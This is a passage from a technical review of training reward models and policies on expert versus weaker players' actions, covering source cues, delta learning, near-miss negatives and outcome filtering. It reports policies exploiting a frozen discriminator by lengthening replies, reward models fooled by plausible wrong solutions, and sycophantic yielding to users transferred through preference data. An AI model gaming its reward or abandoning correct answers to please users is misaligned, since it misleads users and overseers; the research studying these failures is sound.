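They tested the four reward models with best-of-N selection on two tasks, harmlessness and helpfulness, and graded the results with publicly available reward models. The fine-tuned-versus-initial reward model did best of the three that needed no annotators, and it matched or beat the one trained on annotators' preferences. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the replies this reward model selected to the fine-tuned model's own by 67.7% to 17.6% on harmlessness and by 93.2% to 2.9% on helpfulness, with the rest tied.

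Using two versions of one model still leaves some source cues. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's replies also teaches a model GPT-4's style, and Sun and colleagues could tell Qwen2.5-7B from its own instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time. But these cues are habits the policy can acquire, and once it does, they account for less of the score.

Sun and van der Schaar also applied DPO directly to pairs of expert and initial-model responses, and got better results on both tasks than with DPO on annotators' preferences. But they graded the results with reward models, which would exaggerate the benefit if they favoured GPT-4's style.

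### PARED: good at recognising the expert, less good at choosing

PARED produced the earlier result in which a discriminator chose among 16 replies by GPT-OSS-20B. Wiliński and colleagues designed it to limit cues about where a reply came from by giving the discriminator only eight numbers per reply: helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the reply's length. The discriminator therefore can't use phrasing directly, and a developer can see how much weight it gives each number.

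The discriminator recognised the expert far more reliably than it picked a good reply from the 16. Excluding ties, its picks beat a random alternative 62.7% of the time for children and 54.1% of the time for adults, though the adult result is compatible with no benefit.

One control experiment suggests that source cues contributed, so the similarity of the 16 replies may not be the only reason. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write both sets of replies, with instructions suited to the audience for one set and neutral instructions for the other. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen expert reply scores above a randomly chosen reply from the other set, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.676, down from 0.875 in the original comparison with both audiences pooled. Some of the drop probably reflects a smaller gap in quality, so it doesn't measure the effect of source cues exactly.

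PARED did better as a reward for training. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, and its own replies were the negative examples. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained policy to the original Qwen model, ignoring ties. "Ratings only" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without a discriminator.

| Training method | From the original model | After fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations |
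|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, expert's replies over the model's own | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Ratings only | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Of these methods, DPO on pairs of an expert's reply and the model's own reply comes closest to labelling actions purely by who produced them. It brought no improvement when applied to the original model. Applied after fine-tuning, it reached 82.0%, but fine-tuning alone reached 79.0%, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. DPO also had only 250 training steps, against 1,250 for PARED, so the table is not enough to show which objective is better.

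Whether PARED beat training on the ratings alone depended on the model. With Gemma 3-4B, PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1% to 61.8%, with all of the gain coming from replies to children, while training on the ratings alone reached 75.9%. A discriminator that learns how an expert combines several qualities can therefore do worse than a direct measure of those qualities.

### How PARED's policy exploited length

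With the discriminator frozen, the fine-tuned Qwen policy learned to write replies more than twice as long as before because the discriminator gives longer replies higher scores. Based on its weights, and ignoring length's interactions with other features, lengthening a reply to an adult from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the score by about 2.4, which multiplies the odds the discriminator assigns to "expert" by more than ten.

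This happened only when training began from the fine-tuned model. That model's replies were so close to GPT-5.1's on the eight features that the starting AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. The discriminator had little to learn from except small differences such as length, which reinforcement learning then magnified. The result fits Sun and van der Schaar's prediction that comparing an expert with a fine-tuned model is especially risky.

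Refitting the discriminator on the policy's recent replies prevented this. The researchers also tested frozen and refitted discriminators without length as a feature. They judged the runs with and without the length feature in separate batches, so comparisons within a row are the most reliable.

| Start of training and features | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
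| Fine-tuned model, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original model, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned model, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting helped a great deal when the policy was exploiting length, but hardly at all when the discriminator had no access to length. Either refitting or withholding length was enough in this experiment. However, refitting did not make the policy's replies more like the expert's overall. When training started from the fine-tuned model and used refitting, the measured distance between the two sets of replies roughly tripled, even as the judge's ratings of the policy improved.

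### Safety training with pairs from different models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a failure that ordinary benchmarks did not detect. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying the source of the responses. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests, written to defeat the models' safety training, got a fully harmful answer. The table averages their results over the six models.

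| Preferred response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response from an existing human-labelled dataset | Model's own | 56.5% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53.8% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28.3% |
| Preferred response from the human-labelled dataset | Rejected response from the same dataset | 25.7% |
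| Best from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same eleven | 22.2% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14.3% |

A reward model chose the best and worst responses in the fourth, sixth and last rows. In the first three rows, responses were labeled by source, with the model being trained as the "weak player", and the results were by far the worst. GPT-4o's responses were poor positive examples here, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model.

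Most of the improvement in the table comes with the change from labelling responses by source to judging each one. Attacks succeeded about half as often when a reward model chose among responses from several models, although those responses still differed in style. Using only the model's own responses reduced the rate further. The experiment therefore supports judging each response and also taking both responses from one source.

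The training records also suggest that the model relied on cues to a response's source. With GPT-4o's responses as the positive examples, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. When both responses came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for preferred and rejected responses overlapped. But the safest models were trained on moderately different pairs rather than the hardest pairs to separate, perhaps because nearly identical responses contain too little information about safety.

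The seven kinds of data gave nearly the same results on five general benchmarks, so a developer who tested only general ability would have seen no reason to prefer any of them.

Wang and colleagues tried to find the cue responsible. They started from the kind of data in the table's first row, in a test where 51% of attacks succeeded, and made one change at a time:

- **Length.** They made the two groups' average lengths similar, and 49% of attacks succeeded.
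- **Format.** They removed stray markers, speaker labels and bullet points, and 60% succeeded.
- **Relevance.** They kept only pairs in which GPT-4 had rated both responses as equally relevant to the prompt, and 53% succeeded.

With 100 test requests, a two-point difference could easily be chance, and even a nine-point difference may be. No single control made models nearly as safe as training on their own responses did. The researchers suspect that subtler differences explain the gap. Sun and colleagues' results make this plausible, because their classifier could identify a model from its word choice even when length and format didn't reveal it.

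Removing one cue can also lead training to rely on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. The replies became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. They prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't show whether the correction removed a bias or merely moved it, and recommend checking a policy's replies after the reward has been used to select them or to train the policy.

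### Taking both actions from the same source

The most direct remedy is to compare two actions by the same player. When Sun and colleagues tried to identify which of two sampling methods had produced a Llama model's reply, they were right at most 59.6% of the time, so such pairs give a discriminator almost no source cues to learn. Wang and colleagues' results favour this remedy for safety training.

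The drawback is that knowing who acted no longer provides a label, so a person or another model has to judge which of the two actions is better. Avoiding that work was the main reason to use weak players' actions as negative examples. Inserting deliberate errors into expert solutions, as R-AIRL does, takes less work for tasks such as arithmetic, but it is harder to automatically insert a realistic mistake into a Werewolf speech.

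If the labels have to come from the source, a developer can draw on many strong and many weak players, so that one strong player's favourite phrases become less useful for identifying the whole group. *DCRM* (2025) separates data in which the stronger source always wins from data in which a judge compares responses from different sources. The distinction matters because Curci and colleagues show that variety can remove a cue completely only if the cue is unrelated to quality across the whole pool. If strong players tend to write longer speeches, adding more of them leaves length as a cue. Recordings from a public games platform have the same limitation, since many beginners would average out personal habits but not the habits that beginners share.

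### Matching the positions

Cues about who acted can come from the situation as well as from the player's behaviour, and overlapping positions help here too. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) gave an example with simulated robot arms in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, and a discriminator rewarded the learning agent, the "weak player" in this case, for producing camera images like those in the demonstrations.

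In one task, the robot had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It could then recognise the human operators perfectly from those positions alone, and the agent learned little. The agent did much better when the researchers started its attempts from the same positions as the demonstrations. They left the agent and the learning method unchanged, so this is good evidence that matching the positions helps.

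The paper's own method, TRAIL, doesn't need matched starts. It takes the first ten images of each attempt, before the person or agent has done much, and trains the discriminator not to distinguish between the two, because any difference at that stage must be a source cue. In the task with extra blocks, TRAIL reached a reward of about 180 out of 200, while the same method without this constraint reached about 30.

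A developer could run a similar test in Werewolf on remarks made before any player has information, such as greetings. A discriminator that can tell experts from beginners by their greetings is probably using style. The test would miss cues that appear only later, such as the typical length of an expert's accusation.

### Limiting what the reward model sees

A developer can also hide source cues from the reward model. PARED's version without length worked well, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) had a similar result with stories in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained a discriminator to tell human stories from a model's and used its output as part of the reward. When the discriminator read the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated during training. When it read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead, training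 was steadier and the policy's stories won more comparisons.

The chosen features must include whatever makes an action good. For the Seer, a developer might record whether the speech reveals the check, whether it contradicts an earlier claim, and whether the vote matches the accusation. A policy trained on these features would gain nothing by talking longer, but it also couldn't learn anything the features omit, such as how to sound trustworthy.

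Hiding cues doesn't guarantee that a discriminator will learn quality. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty programs, using human repairs as positive examples and the model's own as negative ones. When the discriminator was the only source of reward, the model learned to make small changes, as people do, but its repairs weren't correct any more often. The size of a change is visible in every example and much easier to see than correctness. The source labels helped teach style, but the model needed an automatic check for correctness. When the researchers gave the discriminator's reward only to repairs that passed the program's tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the changes stayed small.

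### Refitting the discriminator

Refitting the discriminator fixed PARED's length problem because the policy could change the length of its replies. Once the policy's replies were longer than the expert's, training on new examples stopped the discriminator from treating great length as a sign of an expert. InversePRM corrects its reward in the same way by refreshing its pool of negative examples.

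Refitting was not enough in the robot experiments. Żołna and colleagues refitted their discriminator throughout training, but the agent could not change where the blocks started, so the discriminator could always use the starting positions to tell the agent from the expert. They also point out that refitting helps less as the agent improves, because the agent's actions become more like the expert's and the discriminator has to rely increasingly on cues unrelated to the task. They reduced this problem by ending the agent's attempts early, so that its successes rarely appeared among the negative examples.

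For a language agent, refitting should therefore work best on habits of wording and length, which the policy controls. It will help less with cues in the position, such as the quality of the opponents that strong players usually face.

### Testing with rewritten actions

A counterfactual test changes the style of an action, keeps its content, and checks whether the score moves. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, built this test into the training of a reward model. For each pair of responses, their method works as follows:

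1. Before training, fixed rules rewrite the preferred response to neutralise formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. Automatic checks discard rewrites that stray too far from the original.
2. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the rewrites against the same rejected response.
3. The method measures how much the lead over the rejected response changes, and adds a penalty if the rejected response comes out ahead.
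4. The pair's weight in the loss is 1 minus this total, with a minimum of 0.1.

Suppose the preferred response leads by 1.2, and two rewrites lead by 0.7 and 1.0. The average change is 0.35, so the pair gets a weight of 0.65. If a response leads only because of its bullet points, removing them changes the lead a lot, so the pair gets a low weight.

On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests reward models with responses whose style is misleading, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on the easy part stayed at about 91% for the smaller model and 90% for the larger. The repeated testing was essential, because an untrained reward model has not yet developed the faults that the test is supposed to detect. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model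 scored 38.5% on the hard part, below the 41.3% it scored without DynaCF.

DynaCF has not been shown to fix a reward model trained on strong and weak players. The researchers used preference pairs as training data, and they did not test reward models for agents or train a policy on the improved scores. The method also needs some pairs in which style does not explain the preference. If every strong Seer speaks at length and every weak Seer speaks briefly, nearly all pairs will get a low weight, and the training data will still contain the same cue.

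The test is useful even without the reweighting. A developer could write two versions of a strong Seer's announcement, a shorter one that keeps the accusation of Player 5 and one of the original length that removes it. In the ideal scores from the Werewolf example, shortening the speech lowers the score by 3.58, while removing the accusation lowers it by only 1.10. A result like that would reveal the fault before the developer trained an agent on the reward.

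## How much weaker the negative examples should be

A developer who labels actions by who took them also has to decide how large the skill gap between the players should be. The weaker player could be a beginner, an intermediate player or someone nearly as good as the expert. As the gap narrows, the distinctions become finer and harder, but more of the labels are wrong.

### Why the size of the gap matters

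Suppose an expert makes a mistake in 8% of positions, and weaker players facing the same positions make mistakes independently of the expert. In each training pair, the expert's action is labeled as better than the weaker player's. The label is right if only the weaker player made a mistake and wrong if only the expert did. In the remaining pairs, the two actions are equally good or equally bad.

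| Weaker player | Mistake rate | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share right, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal | 10% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 56% |
| Middling player | 20% | 18.4% | 6.4% | 74% |
| Beginner | 60% | 55.2% | 3.2% | 95% |

The beginner's labels are the most accurate, but the agent may have stopped making most of a beginner's mistakes. If it still makes half of the near-equal player's mistakes, 30% of the middling player's and 5% of the beginner's, then 1,000 pairs from each contain 46, 55 and 28 correctly labelled mistakes, respectively, that the agent still makes. Other percentages would change which player's examples are most useful, but a middling player's can be more useful than a beginner's or a near-equal's.

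Easy pairs also stop contributing much early in training. In the pairwise loss, the gradient with respect to the difference in scores has magnitude 1 − σ(difference in scores). This is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.018 when the preferred action scores 4 higher. A reward model that already separates experts from beginners will learn little from more such pairs, even if it can't yet distinguish a good move from a slightly worse one.

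### Delta learning: two weak models improve a stronger one

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", even when both are worse than its own. The "weak player" in its main experiments is a smaller model from the same family as the one that supplies the preferred answers.

The first test of the idea used something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. It had learned to write more headings, and nothing in the data set a limit. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1.

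Geng and colleagues' main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They trained it with DPO, always treating the larger model's answer as the preferred one, and compared the results with those from training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which relies on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as a judge.

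| Preference pairs | Preferred model's average | Rejected model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | – | – | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs matched data that had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgements alone. On GSM8K, cloning the answers of the 3B Llama model, which itself scored 75.7%, lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 76.0% to 70.3%, whereas DPO on the Llama pairs raised it to 81.5%. With answers from the Qwen family, cloning helped only when the source model was stronger than the model being trained.

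Labelling the larger model's answer as the better one was noisy, but it worked. GPT-4o's labels matched the size labels on 80.5% of the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size alone. The direction of the labels mattered in a separate test, where an 8B Llama model improved from 63.9 to 64.3 when trained with DPO to prefer its own answers to a 3B model's, and fell to 63.2 when trained on the reversed pairs.

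### Where the gains level off

Geng and colleagues then built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model performed better as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55, but larger gaps made little further difference. Pairings that used the 1.5B model's answers as the preferred ones gave a smaller gain than expected from their gap, probably because that model was much weaker than the one being trained.

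Training the model to prefer a 72B model's answers over those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse than no training. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. This can't be the full explanation, since preferring 32B answers over 14B answers didn't make the model worse than no training.

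For reasoning, the useful gap may be wider. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on maths problems, always taking the rejected solutions from the same 3B model and the preferred ones from increasingly capable models, up to 49B. As the gap widened, the trained model's maths accuracy hardly changed, but its results in other sciences and in coding kept improving. Even the smallest gap, 0.96 points on a 1–5 scale for how well each step follows from the last, was above the level where Geng and colleagues saw gains flatten, though the two studies used different judges and criteria, so their scales aren't directly comparable.

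Lee and colleagues also found that the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality worked about as well as all 16,500. This suggests that many pairs were redundant, though only a comparison with 5,000 random pairs could show whether choosing the largest gaps helped.

They also sampled solutions from one 4B model and paired them in every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Training with DPO on each of the four resulting datasets raised maths accuracy from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one in which incorrect answers were marked as preferred to correct ones. A gain of a point or so from DPO is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right.

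### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and α is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one. Perfect accuracy gives an α of 1, and guessing gives 0. Training on the pairs moves the student towards the stronger teacher's direction and away from the weaker teacher's. At first, this helps the student if:

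(α_strong − α_weak) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × (overlap_strong − overlap_weak)

Each overlap measures how closely that teacher's errors align with the student's. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the left side of the condition is 0.096. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular, so both overlaps are close to zero and the condition usually holds. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student, even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

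The proof assumes that the inputs follow a symmetric bell curve, that a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, and that training stops before the student learns the teachers' errors. The result for most teacher pairs also assumes that the teachers' errors are random relative to the student's, but language models learn from similar text and probably share many errors.

Sharing the student's errors is harmful only when the stronger teacher does it. In the same example, if the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, the condition fails once the correlation between the stronger teacher's errors and the student's exceeds 0.25. If only the weaker teacher shares the student's errors, the right side becomes negative and the condition is easier to meet. The best negative examples would then contain the agent's own mistakes, which is a reason to consider which mistakes a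 weak player makes as well as the size of the gap.

### The recipe at a larger scale

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes the largest use of delta learning among these studies. It pairs preferred answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a much wider gap than in most of the earlier pairings. A 7B reasoning model started with a benchmark average of 70.3. Training it to imitate the 32B model's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs from the same starting point raised it to 72.9.

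The preferred model averaged 83.2, much higher than the student. Cloning a stronger model had helped in Geng and colleagues' Qwen experiments, but here it made the student worse. The developers think this was because the student had already learned from better reasoning data. The benefit of DPO also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which reached 74.1 after DPO and 71.9 without it, in one run each.

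The developers of a 7B chat model first tried pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from a pool of answers by mostly capable models. These raised the average score from 51.9 to 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from an older dataset, apparently because GPT-4.1's choices contained too little contrast when all the answers were good. Including weak models' answers in every pool raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. Pairs labelled only by model size reached 57.6, and a mixture of both kinds of pairs reached 60.4.

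Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, add that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar setup. Geng and Lambert also list practical problems, including a bias towards long answers and models that call themselves ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. *Olmo 3* describes one precaution for chat data, keeping only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

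A wide gap in strength between the two models can also pass on the stronger model's faults. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen3 32B does this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. The 7B Olmo 3 chat model did it 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The rate was 35% after training only on pairs that preferred the 32B model's response to the 0.6B model's, and 0.6% when those preferences were reversed.

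The researchers found no example of this behaviour in the training data. Across 15 pairings of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. So the size of the gap matters separately for each trait on which the players differ, in addition to the source cues described earlier. A developer who chooses players with a wide gap in skill can't assume that they differ only slightly in everything else.

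### What DPO results imply for a separate reward model

Geng and colleagues used DPO for nearly all of their experiments and checked only one other loss, SimPO. Both train the policy directly, so the results don't show how well a separate reward model would work. Some of the findings should carry over, because DPO and the pairwise loss for reward models both fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Blank and colleagues note that the reward that best explains labels from two fixed models is the log ratio of their probabilities, which is also what an ideal discriminator learns. A separate reward model trained on the same pairs would therefore probably also favour giving in to the user. Six other preference losses made models give in at least as much as DPO did.

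DPO moves the policy some distance in the direction of the preferred answers, and the developer can stop when benchmarks stop improving. *Olmo 3* reports that some benchmarks peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs. Reinforcement learning against a separate reward model can move the policy much further in that direction. If the reward model had learned to prefer more headings by comparing answers with two headings to answers with three, it could give its highest score to an answer made entirely of headings.

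A separate reward model must also rank answers that the agent generates. If it was trained only on answers from a 3B and a 1.5B model, it has no examples at the level of a stronger 8B agent and must extrapolate to score that agent's answers. DPO depends on extrapolation too, but its benchmark results show directly whether the policy improved. A separate reward model needs its own test on the agent's answers.

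72B-over-32B pairs may do less harm when used to train a separate reward model. Two excellent answers would give that model a weak or noisy comparison, but training it doesn't directly lower the probability of either answer in the policy. None of these studies tested this.

### Near-miss negatives

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied an arrangement closer to a separate reward model. They made two copies of a language model, trained one on correct answers and the other on incorrect ones, and scored each candidate answer by:

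log probability from the first copy − log probability from the second

This method, called Likra for "likelihood ratio", uses the same formula as the difference between two imitation policies, one for strong players and one for weak players. However, its negative examples are the wrong options in multiple-choice tests rather than a weak player's actions.

Suppose the question is whether table salt or salt water is a compound. The first copy gives table salt a log probability of −2.0 and salt water −1.8, so the wrong answer is slightly ahead. If the second copy gives them −3.5 and −1.2, subtracting its values from the first copy's leaves final scores of 1.5 and −0.6, and table salt wins. The subtraction corrects the error because the second copy gives a high probability to salt water, a typical wrong answer.

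On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original 7B Mistral model scored 60.0%. Training it to imitate correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and Likra reached 81.2%. Likra's score jumped by nearly 15 percentage points when the negative examples increased from 64 to 128, while each doubling of the positive examples added less than one point on average. Results were similar when Likra's first copy was the original model, with no training on correct answers.

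Hamdan and Yuret then varied the negative examples. Wrong options from the same question, which they call near misses, worked best, followed by wrong answers from other questions in the test. Even text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano" as the answer to a chemistry question, gave about 70%. Training the model to imitate correct answers had barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, so the near misses supplied information that the positive examples didn't.

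Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach much science, so the negative examples must bring out knowledge that the model already had. The second copy may instead have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, which would also help on the test questions. The gain from unrelated text can't come from such phrasing, but it was much smaller. An agent's candidate actions aren't written by an examiner, so the improvement may be smaller in a game.

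### Writing plausible mistakes on purpose

A developer can also train a model to produce near misses. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* trained a 7B Qwen model on maths problems with a reversed reward. The reward was highest for solutions that had the wrong final answer but followed the required format and scored well with both a reward model and a language-model judge of the reasoning. This misleading model was the "weak player". In DPO, its solutions were the rejected examples, and correct solutions from the model being trained were the preferred ones.

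The researchers started from models already trained on maths with reinforcement learning. In the table, "ordinary wrong solutions" are incorrect attempts they sampled. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong solutions | Plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

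The plausible solutions were better negatives in every case, but they improved on no DPO by only 0.24 to 0.55 points. The abstract reports a 2.03% average improvement, which doesn't match these averages. The evidence is clearer that ordinary wrong solutions did harm, especially to the smallest model.

Plausible solutions helped as negative examples only when they were certain to be wrong. In a test starting from the original 7B Qwen model, plausible wrong solutions raised the maths average from 33.3 to 34.5. Without the requirement that the final answer be wrong, the average fell to 27.0, because the rejected solutions could then include correct ones.

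The experiment also gives some direct evidence about a separate reward model. Trained on ordinary correct and incorrect solutions, it ranked 98.9% of such pairs correctly. But it gave most of the plausible wrong solutions positive scores, and in one example it scored a wrong solution at 3.34 and a correct one at 3.21. This is a harsh test, since the misleading model was trained to get high scores from that same reward model. Still, reinforcement learning also trains an agent to get high scores from its reward model, and near-perfect accuracy on easy pairs didn't prevent the failure here.

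### Weak-driven learning

*Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker model to find the errors that a stronger one still makes. The "weak player" is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, at first the version before fine-tuning. At each token, the method averages the two models' logits, the raw scores that the models convert into probabilities. It trains both models so that this mixture predicts the correct token, then keeps only the stronger one.

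Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the stronger model gives the wrong one a probability of 2% while the weaker model gives it 40%. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient on a wrong token's logit equals the token's probability, so here it is 0.02. An equal mixture of the two models' logits gives the wrong token a probability of 10.4%. Half of the mixture's gradient reaches the stronger model, so that model receives 0.052, or 2.6 times as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. When both models already give the right token a high probability, the mixture changes little.

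The method also selects training examples by comparing how uncertain the two models are. In the main tests, all the models had the same two passes of training.

| Model | Maths, ordinary fine-tuning | Maths, weak-driven | Coding, ordinary fine-tuning | Coding, weak-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2 | 69.1 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 72.8 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4 | 56.3 | 39.0 | 42.3 |

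In single runs on three maths benchmarks with the 4B model, selecting examples alone raised the average score from 54.4 to 56.3, mixing logits alone raised it to 58.2, and doing both raised it to 59.9. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the weaker model's errors. Chen and colleagues found that mixing two nearly identical models adds almost nothing, so the weaker checkpoint mustn't be too close to the current model.

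This method keeps the correct token as the target and never labels the weaker model's output as bad, so it doesn't penalise the weaker model's sound choices. It doesn't produce a reward model, and it needs a correct answer for every training example.

### Gaps between players and gaps between actions

Delta learning seems to favour a clear gap between the two players, while the work on near misses favours a narrow gap between the two answers. The difference in loss can't explain this, because both the delta-learning pairs and the plausible wrong solutions were used with DPO. The source of the labels is a better explanation. Delta learning labels each answer by which player gave it, so the labels become less reliable when the players are nearly equal. The near-miss experiments take their labels from an answer key, which is reliable even when the wrong answer is plausible.

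Researchers disagree similarly about which preference pairs to select. *Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to any pair whose margin, the difference in reward between the two answers, is small according to one of its reward sources. *HPS* (2025) concentrates on the rejected answers with the highest rewards. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that existing measures of the margin often contradict each other on the same data. They select pairs by how far the model's current margin falls short of the margin it should have, and report better results than with existing measures. By this measure, a pair can have a large gap in quality and still be difficult for the model.

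Weak-driven learning fits this explanation, since the correct token supplies the label and the earlier checkpoint only shows where more training is needed. The loss does affect how training can fail. Weak-driven learning loses its benefit if the weaker model is too close to the stronger one, whereas DPO can make the agent worse if both answers in a pair are better than the agent's own.

In a game such as Werewolf, most actions can't be marked right or wrong, so labels based on ratings need a clear gap between the strong and weak players. Players almost as good as the strong ones are the riskiest source of negative examples, particularly if they play better than the agent. Beginners' actions can be labeled reliably, but beginners may make few of the mistakes the agent still makes. Intermediate players who still make those mistakes are the most promising source, but this is inferred from experiments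 with models, and none of these studies compared human players at different ratings.

A developer with players at many ratings can use both wide and narrow rating gaps by ranking all the players. Comparisons across wide gaps can teach the reward model to recognise serious errors. Comparisons across narrow gaps need averaging over several moves, as in Chen, Shih and Wu's Go model, because a single pair of moves from similarly rated players is only slightly more reliable than chance.

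## Filtering by rating, by outcome or by step

Developers who don't use weak play as negative examples usually discard it and train the agent to imitate the rest. They can filter by player rating, by game result, or by the quality of each step. Every filter removes some good actions along with the mistakes and leaves less training data.

### How many mistakes remain in winning games

Outcome filtering removes fewer mistakes than one might expect, because players often win despite their mistakes. Suppose 20% of the recorded moves are mistakes. Players go on to win 60% of the time after a sound move and 45% of the time after a mistake. The winning games then contain:

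- sound moves: 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 of all recorded moves
- mistakes: 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09 of all recorded moves

Mistakes make up 0.09 / 0.57, or 15.8%, of the moves the developer keeps. The developer has discarded 43% of the moves, about three quarters of them sound, to lower the share of mistakes from 20% to 15.8%.

Filtering by outcome helps even less in long games, where a single move rarely decides the result. If a mistake lowers the chance of winning by only 3 percentage points and players win half their games, keeping only the winning games reduces the share of moves that are mistakes from 20% to 19.0%. The filter works much better when one mistake usually causes failure, as when a wrong edit makes a program fail its tests. If attempts succeed 60% of the time after a sound step and 10% after a mistake, keeping only the successful attempts reduces the share of mistakes from 20% to 4%.

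A rating averages over many games, so filtering by rating depends less on luck. The strong players in an earlier example made mistakes in 8% of positions, so if the developer keeps all their games, 8% of the kept moves are mistakes. Dropping the games they lost lowers that share to 6.1% but removes another 41% of the data.

### StarCraft: better games but too few of them

Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tested both filters in *AlphaStar Unplugged* on human games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and see only part of the map. They started with 1.4 million online games by players in the top 22%, those rated above 3500 on a scale that runs to about 7000. The players their stricter filters removed as weak were therefore good amateurs, not beginners. Each game gives two recordings, one from each player's side.

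The researchers cloned different subsets of the recordings and measured how often each agent beat the strongest built-in bot that plays by the rules.

| Recordings used for cloning | Number | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Players above 3500, then wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

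The strict filters in the second and third rows probably did badly because they left too little data, not because the best players' games are bad to train on. In the last row, fine-tuning on an even smaller set of wins by even better players raised the win rate from 84% to 89%.

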